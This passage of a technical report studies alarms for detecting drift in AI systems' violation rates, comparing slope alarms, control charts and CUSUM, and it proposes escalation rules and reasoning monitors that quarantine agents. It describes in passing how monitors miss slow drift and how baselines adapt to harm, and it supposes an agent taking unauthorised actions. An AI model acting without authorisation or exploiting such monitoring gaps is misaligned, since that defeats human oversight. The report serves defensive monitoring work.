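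The hospital's existing alarm fired when a measurement stayed outside a fixed range for seven readings in a row, about 14 minutes. For heart rate, the range was 40 to 120 beats a minute. The slope alarm fired if a line fitted to the last four hours of a measurement, whatever its level, rose or fell by more than 15 beats a minute, 10 breaths a minute or 1°C. Van Rossum and colleagues also tested a level alarm with limits based on each patient's first 24 hours. An alarm counted as early if it came in the 24 hours before the diagnosis and the complication could plausibly explain it.

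| Alarm | Complications with an early alarm | Complications with an alarm before or during treatment | Alarms per patient per day | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels | 39% | 61% | 0.49 | 59% |
| Levels set for each patient | 56% | 78% | 1.81 | 83% |
| Slope over four hours | 50% | 78% | 3.47 | 94% |

The slope alarm gave early warning of nine complications, two more than the fixed-level alarms did. But over the 3,999 hours of recordings, it went off about 580 times, compared with about 80 for the fixed-level alarms, or about 250 more alarms for each additional early warning. Only about 35 alarms were true with either method, so nearly all the additional ones were false.

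Some of the slope alarm's early warnings may also have been luck. Suppose its alarms came at random and one in six was relevant to a given complication, since there were three vital signs and each could rise or fall. At 3.47 alarms a day, 44% of 24-hour periods would contain a relevant alarm by chance, close to the 50% observed. The same calculation gives under 10% for the fixed-level alarm, well below the 39% observed. Real alarms tend to cluster, which would lower both chance figures, but the slope alarm's advantage is clearly less impressive than it first appears.

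The comparison doesn't show which alarm would be earlier at the same false-alarm rate. Van Rossum and colleagues tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 hours but kept the permitted change the same. A stricter slope limit would have caused fewer alarms, but it might also have lost the two additional early warnings. The alarm with individual levels is a more useful comparison. It gave early warning of ten complications with about half as many alarms as the slope alarm, which suggests that using a patient's own baseline helped more than using the trend.

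Raising the fixed-level alarm's limits after surgery and during the day, and making it wait longer before firing, together gave early warning of 11 of 18 complications (61%) at only 0.59 alarms a day. This result needs confirmation, because each of the three changes makes the alarm less sensitive and reduced early detection when used alone. The sample was also small, and van Rossum and colleagues chose the settings using the same patients.

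### Whether the trend adds information

A slope could be a poor alarm by itself but still improve a prediction based on the current level. *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019) looked for evidence on this from patients whose vital signs were measured by staff every few hours. The reviewers screened 7,366 references and found only two eligible studies, neither a controlled trial. They rated the certainty of the evidence low for one and very low for the other.

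The stronger of the two was Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016), *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration*, which covered 269,999 hospital admissions. As Brekke and colleagues report, it tested whether adding a trend to the current reading helped predict which patients would die, have a cardiac arrest or need intensive care. It measured the chance of ranking a patient who deteriorated as higher risk than one who didn't. Adding the slope of the previous six readings raised this chance by 1.3 percentage points on average, while adding only the change since the previous reading lowered it by 0.2 points.

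This fits the noise calculations for AI metrics, in which the difference between two readings was nearly useless but a line fitted to more readings was better. The effect of adding the slope also varied by vital sign. It raised the figure for heart rate from 63% to 66% and for systolic blood pressure from 61% to 64%, but lowered it for oxygen saturation from 59% to 57%. For breathing rate, the best addition was the highest earlier reading, which is a level rather than a trend.

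Quinten, van Meurs and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 359 patients with suspected infection (*Repeated vital sign measurements in the emergency department predict patient deterioration*, 2018). Adding the slope over the first three hours to the first reading improved the ranking from 74.6% to 75.8% for average blood pressure and from 66.3% to 68.6% for breathing rate. It made almost no difference for heart rate or temperature. For blood pressure, the gap between the highest and lowest readings was more useful than the slope and raised the figure to 80%. However, the study provides little evidence about early warning, because 76 of the 106 patients counted as deteriorating already met the definition on arrival.

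Continuous measurements gave a less favourable result. *Association of Continuously Measured Vital Signs With Respiratory Insufficiency* (van Goor, Vernooij and colleagues, 2022) analysed 334 COVID-19 patients, 66 of whom developed severe breathing problems. Sensors recorded their vital signs about every 30 seconds. Average heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation over the four hours before the problem were each strongly associated with it, but none of the three slopes over that period reached the study's 1% significance level. The heart rate slope did better over eight hours.

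Van Goor and colleagues suggest that continuous data vary more because they capture short peaks and dips as patients move and rest. The length of the window probably matters too. Six readings taken about four hours apart span most of a day, whereas van Goor's main window covered four hours. That window contained about 300 measurements, but their errors were not independent. A walk down the corridor raises many readings in a row, so the measurements contain much less information about the slope than 300 independent ones would.

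The two studies also differed in what they tested. Churpek and colleagues tested whether adding the slope to the current reading improved prediction, while van Goor and colleagues tested each measure separately. A slope could have little predictive value alone and still help to interpret a high reading.

In a larger study, patients who later died did show a worsening trend, but their level was already worse at the start. Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, followed 11,331 patients through their first three days on a ward. The score combines several vital signs, and a higher score is worse. Among patients who died on days 4 to 7, the fitted line started at 4.8 and rose by 0.45 points a day. Among the others, it started at 2.0 and fell by 0.11 points a day. At those slopes, the initial gap of 2.8 points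 would take five days to double. The groups also overlapped, with some survivors getting worse and some of those who died improving. Loisa and colleagues concluded that they couldn't yet recommend a trend threshold for individual patients.

People may be better than a fixed slope limit at deciding which trends matter. In *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, nurses on a surgical ward checked graphs of heart rate and breathing rate six times a day, and doctors checked them once a day. They recognised all 17 abnormal trends among 56 patients in time. The study was mainly meant to test whether staff found the system acceptable, so it doesn't show whether an automatic alarm would have given earlier warning.

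### What carries over to AI monitoring

Daily rhythms also affect monitoring of live traffic. Suppose a chatbot's violation rate swings smoothly between 1% and 3% every day as different groups of users come online. At its steepest, the rate rises at 6.3 percentage points a day, more than 60 times as fast as the ramp in the running example. A slope measured over four hours would therefore react to the daily cycle and miss the drift. Averaging over each full day removes the cycle, but a slope alarm then needs many days of averages. A fixed test set avoids the problem because its prompts don't change with the time of day.

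The sevenfold increase in alarms doesn't apply to AI monitoring. Van Rossum and colleagues chose their slope limits from a range that seemed medically reasonable, not from the noise in the estimated slope. In the running example, a 13-day slope with a limit of three standard errors raises a false alarm only about once in 1,000 days. An AI team can also reduce the noise by running more test prompts on copies of the model, which a hospital can't do with a patient.

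Hospital doctors know from many earlier patients that fast breathing is usually a bad sign, so they know which trends to look for. AI teams often lack this knowledge. In Şenol's dialogues, replies became more similar as accuracy collapsed, and someone who regarded stability as a sign of quality would have mistaken the trend for an improvement. Before putting a rate alarm on a measure, an AI team therefore needs examples of real failures to check which way the measure moves when they occur.

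A team with a year of stored daily scores could run the missing comparison without waiting for new failures. It would set a slope alarm, a control limit and a CUSUM to the same false-alarm rate on stable months, then run all three on the months with known problems. Random alarms at the same rate would show how many early warnings to expect by chance. With only a few known problems, a difference of one or two early warnings would mean little, as with the 18 complications in Amsterdam.

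## False alarms in production monitoring

The false-alarm rates calculated so far assume that a stable system's scores vary only through random noise. In live systems, scores can vary for other reasons too. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who run machine-learning systems in banking, e-commerce and technology. One participant said that monitoring when metrics go up or down wasn't hard, but added, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

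An alarm can therefore be false even when the change that triggered it is real. How much this matters depends on what caused the change and on whether the alarm uses a slope, a running total or the state of a single conversation.

### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose the team in the running example scores 1,000 live conversations a day instead of a fixed test set. Business customers make riskier requests and mostly work on weekdays, so the violation rate is 2.4% from Monday to Friday and 1.0% at weekends. The weekly average is still 2%, and the same pattern repeats every week.

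A 7-day average removes the weekly cycle because every window contains five weekdays and two weekend days. The cycle still affects a 7-day slope, because the weekend's position in the window changes each day.

| Window ends on | Expected 7-day slope (limit 0.25) | Expected 13-day slope (limit 0.098) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Tuesday | −0.05 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Thursday | 0.15 | 0.06 |
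| Friday | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Saturday | 0 | −0.04 |
| Sunday | −0.25 | −0.06 |

The 7-day alarm would go off on about half of all Fridays. The 13-day alarm would go off on about one Thursday in eight.

The weekly cycle affects other alarms less. Weekday scores would exceed the 3.33% control limit about once every seven weeks. A CUSUM total would rise by about two standard deviations during the working week, two-fifths of the way to its limit, and usually fall back to zero at the weekend. A monitor that judges each action separately doesn't measure a trend that the cycle could distort.

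The simplest remedy is to subtract last week's average from this week's, which removes the weekly cycle. The ramp in the running example would produce a difference of 0.7 points, almost exactly three standard errors, by about day 13, so this comparison would detect it about as fast as the 13-day slope.

A separate baseline for each day of the week requires more history. After eight weeks, each day's average still has a standard error of 0.16 points. Holidays are harder because each comes only once a year. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how shopping days such as Black Friday temporarily inflate measures of user activity at Meta. The paper recommends comparing a Monday with each of the previous days individually, so that the comparison covers both weekdays and weekends, instead of with Sunday alone or one average for the week.

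### Changes in the mix of users and tasks

A gradual change in who uses a system can look exactly like a gradual change in its behaviour. Suppose 80% of conversations are ordinary chat, with a violation rate of 1%, and 20% are riskier tasks, with a rate of 6%. The overall rate is 2%. If the riskier share then grows by two percentage points a day, the overall rate rises by 0.1 points a day and reaches 5% on day 30. This is the same ramp as in the running example, even though the system's behaviour on each kind of task has not changed.

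No alarm on the overall rate can distinguish the two cases. A rate alarm and a CUSUM would both fire, and both would be false alarms about the system. The alarm at the 5% action threshold would arguably be justified, because one conversation in 20 now contains a violation, and violations can harm users whatever the reason for the increase.

Tracking each group separately solves the problem if the team knows which groups matter. In four of the seven sessions that Leest and colleagues held, teams divided their metrics by categories such as country or customer type. One team found that a shift affected every group, though in different ways, which suggested a fault inside the system. The cause was an outage in a service the system relied on.

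A team can also keep a single score by giving each group a fixed weight. With weights of 80% and 20%, the score in the example stays at 2% throughout. However, the score becomes noisier because the shrinking group keeps its large weight while supplying fewer conversations. By day 30, the standard deviation of the daily score has grown from 0.44 to 0.59 percentage points.

Automatic messages can cause false alarms when a monitor treats them as user prompts. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. Tool notices and other automatic messages entered the same stream, and their technical vocabulary set off alarms. Filtering them out removed an estimated 80% of the false alarms, although that figure comes only from Wang's own sessions.

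### Updates to the judge

If a provider updates the language model that acts as judge, the score can jump on a day when the monitored system hasn't changed.

If the new judge also flags 1% of the replies that the old one passed, the measured violation rate rises from 2% to 2.98%. The 13-day slope would exceed its limit on days 5 to 8 after the update and then return to normal. A CUSUM would pass its limit on about day 3, and its total would keep growing until someone reset the baseline. The update therefore affects methods that rely on a fixed baseline for longer than it affects rate alarms. If the judge also decides whether an agent may proceed, the update would block about ten more acceptable actions per thousand, starting immediately.

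The team can prevent this by freezing the judge at one version. That works only while the provider keeps the version available, and any errors in that version remain.

Anchor items are a more flexible remedy. The team saves a fixed set of replies and has each new judge score them. Since the replies don't change, any difference in scores must come from the judge. With 5,000 saved replies, the new judge in the example would flag about 50 more than the old one, and the team could measure the jump to within about 0.14 percentage points (one standard error). The team can then adjust the baseline, but it has to replace some anchors from time to time because old replies may not contain new kinds of violation.

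*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule for AI agents in financial institutions. Its monitor uses an embedding model to turn an agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers, then compares recent reasoning with a baseline of approved examples. When a provider updates the agent's underlying model, the agent would be suspended until staff had built and approved a new baseline. The embedding model would also be kept at one version, because changing it invalidates every baseline. These rules avoid meaningless comparisons, but each update to the agent's model takes the agent out of service.

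### Comparison with a control group

A control group deals with cycles, traffic changes and judge updates together. The team keeps a random share of users on the old version of the system and scores both groups with the same judge. It sets its alarm on the difference between their scores, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out.

This makes the score noisier. If the team divides its 1,000 daily conversations equally between the groups, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.89 points, twice that of the original score. To get back to 0.44 points with an equal split, the team would need to score 4,000 conversations a day. With only 10% of the 1,000 conversations in the control group, the standard deviation is 1.48 points.

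A control group also hides any harm that affects both versions. If users discover a new way to get round the rules of both, the difference stays at zero. If a provider replaces the model behind a service and no longer offers the old one, the team has nothing to compare the new model with.

In two of Leest and colleagues' sessions, teams measured the effect of their systems with a related method, making predictions for a small share of cases without acting on them. Teams in two other sessions said regulation or business risk prevented them from withholding action. Keeping users on an older version of a chatbot is usually less risky, unless the new version fixes a safety problem.

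### Autocorrelation

The formula for the standard error of a slope assumes that each day's error is independent of the previous day's. In practice, a slow server or a temporary fault in the grader can affect several days in a row, so that their errors are correlated (autocorrelation).

Suppose consecutive daily errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day of separation. The spread of a single score is still 0.44 points, but the true standard error of a 13-day slope is 46% larger than the formula gives. A limit set at three standard errors is really at about two. Rough calculations give these average times between new false alarms:

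| Alarm | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Control limit on single scores | 740 days | About 740 days |
| 13-day slope | 1,000 days | About 125 days |
| CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | 930 days | One to two months |

When errors tend to have the same sign, CUSUM is affected most because it adds them up. A slope gives older days negative weights, so some of the shared error cancels. This partly offsets the usual advantage of accumulating charts over rate alarms.

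The team can set a realistic limit by calculating the slope in many past windows and using the spread of those slopes. But a year of stable history contains only 28 non-overlapping 13-day windows, which leaves the estimated spread uncertain by about 14%. Narayanan and Nagaraj list autocorrelation as an open problem for their method and suggest resampling blocks of consecutive observations so that the test data keep the same dependence over time.

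### Rare events

When events are very rare, a single one can look like a trend. Suppose an AI agent takes an unauthorised action about once every 50 days. The daily count averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The three-sigma control limit is therefore 0.44, which any single action exceeds.

The slope alarm does no better. One event on the latest day of a 13-day window produces a slope of 6/182, or 0.033 actions a day per day. This exceeds the three-standard-error limit of 0.031, so the alarm fires that day and clears the next. It shows that an event happened, but not whether such events are becoming more common.

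If the true rate doubled, a year would contain about 15 events instead of 7, so the team would need most of a year to be fairly sure the rate had changed. Investigating each event is better, as supporters of judging individual actions recommend.

### Many metrics at once

A team that monitors 50 independent metrics, each with an in-control run length of 370 days, should expect a false alarm every 7.4 days on average (370/50). If a real problem occurred once every three months, the team would receive about 12 false alarms for each true one, even if every alarm worked as designed.

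The team could make each alarm stricter. Each would need a run length of 18,500 days to bring the rate back to one false alarm in 370 days across all 50 metrics. The control limit would move from three standard deviations to about four, and the ramp would pass it on day 18 instead of day 14. A CUSUM with the same change in run length would fire on day 11 instead of day 8. Either change would remove 98% of the false alarms and delay detection by only three or four days, but this assumes that the team can trust such extreme limits, which autocorrelation and rare events make doubtful.

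Real metrics are rarely independent. Shankar and colleagues describe data at Meta with tens of thousands of features (the individual inputs to a model), many of which measure nearly the same thing, so one fault can set off hundreds of alarms. Their system, GATE, groups features that move together, averages the deviations within each group, and compares those averages with earlier days' averages.

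GATE was tested on about a month of data from each of two Instagram systems. At a setting meant to catch 90% of the bad days, its precision (the share of alarms that were real) averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The ratio was 2.9 on the system with fewer failures and 1.3 on the other. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small number of bad days and concern corrupted data, not harmful replies.

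A participant in Leest and colleagues' study described a simpler approach. The participant's team treated a change as important only when several signals moved together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of the model's predictions.

### Rolling baselines

Many products try to avoid these problems by updating the baseline continually. AWS warns that if the baseline is frozen when an agent is released, the alarm will eventually flag every day as abnormal, because normal use changes. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or longer for stable ones.

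In a typical formula, given by Shankar and colleagues, an alarm fires when a day's value is more than z standard deviations from the average, with both calculated over the previous seven days. If a harmless change, such as a judge update, shifts the metric to a new level, the alarms stop within about a week. A fixed baseline would keep producing them until someone changed it.

But seven days are too few to estimate the noise well. If z is 3, a stable series will exceed the upper limit about once every two months, compared with once every two years for a limit based on a long history of data. When a week happens to be unusually quiet, the next ordinary day looks extreme.

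The more serious problem is that the baseline adapts to slow, harmful drift, as the seven-day average did with the ramp. Splunk describes an adaptive threshold that follows a computer's processor use upwards from 60% without an alert, until even 95% counts as normal. Splunk's remedy is another monitor that checks for gradual shifts in the threshold, which is effectively a trend alarm on the baseline.

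Comparing with an older baseline would also work. If the team in the running example compared the average of its latest 30 days with the average of its first 30, the difference would reach three standard errors on day 14 of the ramp. The team could use the rolling baseline to find sudden faults and the original one to find drift, but someone would have to decide whether each gradual change was acceptable.

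Rate alarms have a similar weakness, because a drift slower than the slope limit can continue indefinitely without reliably triggering them. If the violation rate rises by 0.02 points a day, it takes 150 days to reach 5%, and the expected 13-day slope stays at a fifth of the alarm limit throughout. Noise may trigger an occasional alarm, but it would soon clear and look like any other false alarm. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would fire around day 26, when the rate was about 2.5%. A longer window lets the slope alarm detect slower drifts but adds lag, and some drifts will always be too slow for it to detect.

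### A reference sample of the wrong size

Even with the right baseline, a mistake in setting the limit can make almost every alarm false. Narayanan and Nagaraj show this in a simulation of 17 agents. For the most important agents, their monitor compares the average of 500 approved examples of reasoning with the average of the latest 100. The limit has to be based on how far apart these averages are when nothing has changed.

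The monitor flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time when its limit was based on ordinary distances within the 500 approved examples. To set this limit, the team splits the examples into two halves many times, measures the distance between the halves each time, and chooses a limit that only 5% of the distances exceed.

The halves contain 250 examples each, while the live sample contains only 100 and is therefore noisier. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size:

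two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
live comparison: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The variance is 50% larger in live use. For a single score such as the violation rate, this would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to only about 11%. But the monitor in the simulation combines 128 numbers, and their random errors largely average out, so the distance for an unchanged agent hardly varies. In live use that distance is typically 50% larger, which puts it well beyond the limit nearly every time.

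For less important agents, the same shortcut had the opposite effect. They had only 50 approved examples, so the halves contained 25 each and were noisier than the live comparison. The limit was more than twice as high as it should have been, and one agent that had drifted triggered only a mild warning.

The solution is to draw two random samples from the approved examples, one of 500 and one of 100, with replacement, and measure the distance between them. With limits set this way, the monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. This perfect score is weak evidence of performance in practice, because the drift was large and the data were artificial vectors, not real agents' reasoning. The warning about sample sizes applies to any monitor that compares a recent sample with a reference sample. A slope alarm avoids this mistake because it has no separate reference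 sample.

### What engineers do with alarms

Each false alarm takes someone's time, and people respond by paying less attention to alarms. At Meta, engineers at first received an alert whenever the share of usable values in a feature dropped by more than 30%. Shankar and colleagues report that false alarms were so frequent that the engineers silenced the alerts. Some improved precision by adjusting the thresholds by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

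Automatically generated checks can be even less precise. *Auto-Validate* (2021) reports that checks suggested by a Google tool, without human review, raised false alarms on over 90% of the text columns in a production data set. Checks suggested by an Amazon tool did so on over 20%. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and both tools are designed for an engineer to review the suggestions first.

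*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) is based on interviews with engineers responsible for machine-learning systems. One said, "You typically ignore most alerts," and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. The same engineer could remember only one alert, years earlier, serious enough to get up for at night. Another said that new colleagues panicked during their first two turns on call, so the team had them shadow someone until they had learned the usual patterns.

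Experienced engineers still preferred to see the alarms and filter them themselves, because a familiar false alarm can be informative to someone who knows the system. That knowledge is lost when people leave, and several teams had checks whose limits nobody could explain after the engineer who set them had gone. A rate alarm's limit may be especially hard to explain, because it depends on the window length, the noise and the number of prompts, none of which is obvious from a number such as 0.098 points a day.

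More recent studies describe the same difficulties. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who reported that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 15 reported problems with alert quality or thresholds and 9 reported difficulty telling drift from seasonal change or noise.

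Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other sources outside academic publishing. The studies of alert fatigue are therefore a good guide to how people react to false alarms, but we can't rely on them to estimate how often an alarm on a language model's violation rate would be false.

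Software can reduce the number of alarms that reach people. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a large cloud system in which more than 10,000 rules produced about 300,000 alerts a day. A filter cut this by 95%, which still left about ten a minute, so another program selected the ones that needed an engineer. The filter's results also led to more than 300 suggestions for better rules, and engineers adopted nearly 100 of them.

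One company in Shankar and Garcia's study was developing a model that would hide the kinds of alerts engineers had usually ignored. This could work well for repeated technical faults. It is riskier for slow drift, because the early alarms concern small changes that engineers may reasonably ignore, and the model would then learn to hide later alarms too.

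## Building an escalation rule from several alarms

A team can combine different kinds of alarm to cover much of what each one misses. A slope alarm clears itself after a step change and can miss slow drift, a CUSUM gives misleading results when its baseline is wrong, and neither can stop a single harmful action. The team can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, using a low-effort check for an alarm that is often false and a rollback only when the harm is serious.

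### Three tiers

The table gives one such rule for the running example. The limits on the slope, the CUSUM and the extra sample follow from the noise in the daily score. The deadlines and the people responsible are suggestions for an organisation to adapt.

| | Ticket | Investigation | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 13-day slope above 0.066 points a day | CUSUM total above 22.1 violations, or an extra sample above 2.44% | A daily score of 5% or more, or one severe event |
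| False-alarm budget | Four or five a year | One every two years | None expected from the score; one mistaken pause a month from checks for severe events |
| Who responds | A script, then the engineer on call | The system's owner | The engineer on call, without needing approval |
| Deadline | Extra sample the same day, result read by next morning | Start the same day; fix, accept or roll back within five days | Pause at once; roll back within an hour |
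| Closes when | Two extra samples, a week apart, are both at or below 2.44% | The cause is fixed and an extra sample is at or below 2.44%, or the owner accepts the new level in writing | The repaired version passes an extra sample and a second person approves the restart |

The slope limit for a ticket is two standard errors, because at three the CUSUM would detect the ramp first and the ticket would add nothing. The looser limit causes more false alarms, but a script handles each ticket by running the daily test set nine more times. The limit for those 9,000 results is 2.44%, the same as for a release test of that size. Two extra samples per false ticket would add about a quarter to the year's testing. Getting the same precision every day would take nine times as many prompts.

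A sudden jump can also trigger the ticket, but if the previous 12 days were stable, a single score must be about 4.5 standard deviations above the baseline. Lucas and Saccucci suggested a limit of about this size for use alongside an accumulating chart.

The ticket matters most after a model update, when the team is unsure of the CUSUM's baseline. The team can run 9,000 prompts at release and compare later extra samples with that result. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of 0.21 points, so a rise of 0.63 points (three standard errors) would start an investigation.

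An escalation rule needs a short list of severe events, agreed in advance, such as sending customer records outside the company or deleting production data. The monitor has to pause the agent before any of these actions takes effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps working while a person reviews its action, the rejection may arrive after later steps have already had effects. Xie's possible responses include falling back to another system and suspending a single feature, so stopping doesn't always require switching off the whole system.

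Every condition for closing an alarm depends on the level, not the slope. The level is measured against the original baseline unless the owner has accepted a new one. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found the familiar trade-off between fixed and moving baselines in simulated groups of AI agents. Because of this trade-off, a person has to decide when the baseline should change. A small lasting rise, for example to 2.3%, could still go undetected in both extra samples, and the CUSUM would take about three weeks on average to detect it.

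### A steady ramp

With the noise removed, the rule works as follows on the ramp:

| Day | True rate | 13-day slope (limit 0.066) | CUSUM total (limit 22.1) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.003 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.018 | 0.8 | None |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.038 | 5.4 | None |
| 7 | 2.7% | 0.062 | 13.9 | None |
| 8 | 2.8% | 0.073 | 19.7 | Ticket opens; extra sample of 2.8% starts an investigation |
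| 9 | 2.9% | 0.082 | 26.5 | CUSUM also fires |
| 13 | 3.3% | 0.100 | 63.7 | Deadline to fix, accept or roll back |

On day 8, the extra sample has about a 98% chance of exceeding 2.44%. The ticket therefore brings the investigation forward by only a day, a small benefit given the additional tickets opened while the baseline is sound. The deadline falls 17 days before the violation rate reaches 5%. If noise opens the ticket as early as day 5, the first extra sample might miss the rise, but the second would come on day 12, when the rate is 3.2%.

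### A step that stays below the action threshold

Suppose the violation rate jumps from 2% to 4% and stays there. A rule with only the 5% threshold would not trigger unless a measured rate exceeded the threshold by chance.

| Day | True rate | 13-day slope (limit 0.066) | CUSUM total (limit 22.1) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.066 | 17.8 | Ticket opens; extra sample of 4% starts an investigation |
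| 2 | 4% | 0.121 | 35.6 | CUSUM also fires |
| 6 | 4% | 0.231 | 107 | Deadline to fix, accept or roll back |
| 13 | 4% | 0 | 231 | If nobody has acted, every alarm stays open |

The slope barely reaches its limit on day 1, so the ticket has only an even chance of opening that day. The CUSUM will almost certainly have fired by day 2. On day 13 the slope is back to zero, but an extra sample would still show 4%, so the ticket can't close.

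The true rate stays below 5%, but the daily score will reach 5% by chance on about 7% of days and trigger a rollback. That does little harm here, because the violation rate really has doubled.

### A one-day spike

In the third history, a fault in the grader produces 42 violations in one morning's test. The fault ends before the script runs the extra sample, and the count returns to 20.

| Day | Violations | 13-day slope (limit 0.066) | CUSUM total (limit 22.1) | Response |
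|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0.073 | 19.8 | Ticket opens; extra sample of 2.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.060 | 17.6 | Slope is below its limit; ticket stays open |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 6.5 | None |
| 8 | 20 | −0.012 | 4.3 | Second extra sample of 2.0%; ticket closes |
| 10 | 20 | −0.036 | 0 | None |

The CUSUM comes close to firing. A count of 25 on day 2 would trigger it, and ordinary variation has about a one in three chance of pushing the total over the limit before it falls back. If it fires, the investigation should be short, because the ticket already contains a clean sample and an explanation.

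The engineer should still read the 42 flagged replies on day 1. If any shows a severe event, the system stops even though the average has recovered. A spike to 50 or more would also stop it.

### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

Suppose two alarms each fire falsely about once in 740 days. If either is enough to start an investigation, the team will investigate a false alarm about once in 370 days, because the two rates add. If the team requires both on the same day, and the alarms are independent, the probability that both fire falsely on a given day is 1/740 × 1/740, or about once in 1,500 years.

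A slope alarm and a CUSUM are not independent, because they use the same scores. A CUSUM false alarm usually follows a run of high scores, which also raises the fitted slope. A rough calculation suggests that the slope would exceed two standard errors in about one CUSUM false alarm in five, compared with one in 44 if the two were independent.

Requiring both alarms also delays the investigation on the ramp until the slower one fires, and in a very slow drift the CUSUM's warning might go unused. Accepting either alarm avoids both problems, and the team can keep the overall false-alarm rate at one in 740 days by allowing each alarm one false alarm in 1,480 days. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5, that means raising h from 4.77 to about 5.45, and it would still detect the ramp on day 9.

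*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the same addition for two alarms, one on the system and one on the language model that judges it. If nothing has changed, the chance that either alarm ever fires is at most the sum of their separate false-alarm limits, even when the alarms are correlated.

### Confirming an alarm with new data

A fresh sample avoids the problem of shared scores. Its sampling noise is independent of the noise that triggered the ticket, so the probabilities multiply. With four or five false tickets a year and about a 0.2% chance that a fresh sample exceeds 2.44% by luck, a false ticket would lead to an investigation about once a century. The extra sample can take hours, whereas waiting for more daily scores takes days.

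Some rules instead require a second high reading before escalating. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes AI agents that screen customers for financial institutions. In one version, a search for a repair begins when the share of reviewed flags that prove false is five percentage points above its earlier level for two consecutive windows. In the running example, two consecutive scores above 2.89% (two standard deviations) would occur by chance about once in 2,000 days. The ramp passes that level on day 9, so the rule could fire on day 10. The second reading helps because each daily score has new noise, whereas slopes from overlapping windows share some of the same noise.

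Neither method removes errors with a lasting cause. If a judge update has raised the measured violation rate, the extra sample will show the same rise. The investigation should therefore begin by checking the judge on anchor items. Li runs this check as an alarm on items that people have already labelled. If that alarm fires before the system alarm, or within a set number of items after it, Li concludes that the judge changed.

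Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. When the judge moved to a different model version, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter judging prompt also affected the system alarm, and the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A finding that the judge is the cause can hide a real fault if the system and the judge change together, so the team should recalibrate the judge and then take another extra sample.

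Li also varies the amount of checking instead of waiting for an alarm. A cheap model scores every item, and a more expensive judge scores a share that grows as evidence of a problem accumulates. This cost 21–28% as much as using the expensive judge on every item, compared with 43% when that judge always scored 30% of items. However, detection was slower, and for the faintest drift the method did no better than a matched fixed budget.

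Even a confirmed alarm doesn't show which correction is needed. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, three changes in the screening rules all caused the agents to flag too many customers, but each required a different kind of correction.

### Soft flags and quarantine

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a monitor for agents' written reasoning that uses a two-stage rule of this kind. In the table, δ is the limit on the distance from approved examples.

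| Stage | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Soft flag | Distance above δ and up to 1.5δ | A person reviews a random sample of recent reasoning; the agent keeps working |
| Hard flag | Distance above 1.5δ, or a soft flag that stays open too long | The agent is quarantined, along with agents that depend on it, and must pass full validation before returning |

A single limit would have to be used to decide both whether an agent deserves a look and whether to take it offline. With two stages, most false alarms lead only to a human review, which takes little effort. A false quarantine could be disruptive, since one failed agent in the simulation put six others out of service. A soft flag may stay open for 2 days for the most important agents, 5 for the middle group and 14 for the least important.

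The time limit is worth copying because it prevents a moderate problem from remaining under review forever. But the rule responds to level and persistence, not slope, so it doesn't flag an agent whose distance rises steadily from 0.5δ to 0.9δ.

The budget for soft flags may be too high. Narayanan and Nagaraj allow false flags in 5% of monitoring windows for the most important agents, 1% for the middle group and 10% for the rest. Their simulated institution has four, six and seven agents in these groups. If no agent had changed, the expected number of false flags per round would be 4 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.10, or 0.96. With daily rounds, staff would review about one healthy agent a day on average.

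The simulation didn't test the soft stage, because every drifted agent was at a distance of at least 3.3δ and went straight to quarantine. It also provides little evidence that the false-alarm rate is right, since with these budgets about 55% of rounds would produce no flags for the ten unchanged agents.

### Back-testing the rule

Before relying on an escalation rule, a team can run it on stable data and count the false alarms at each tier. A year of real scores is too short for this. A CUSUM that averages one false alarm every 930 days has a 68% chance of raising none in a year, and a year without alarms is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three false alarms a year. To measure the rate to within about 10%, the team needs around 100 false alarms, or 93,000 simulated days, which it can generate by resampling blocks of consecutive days from the stable data.

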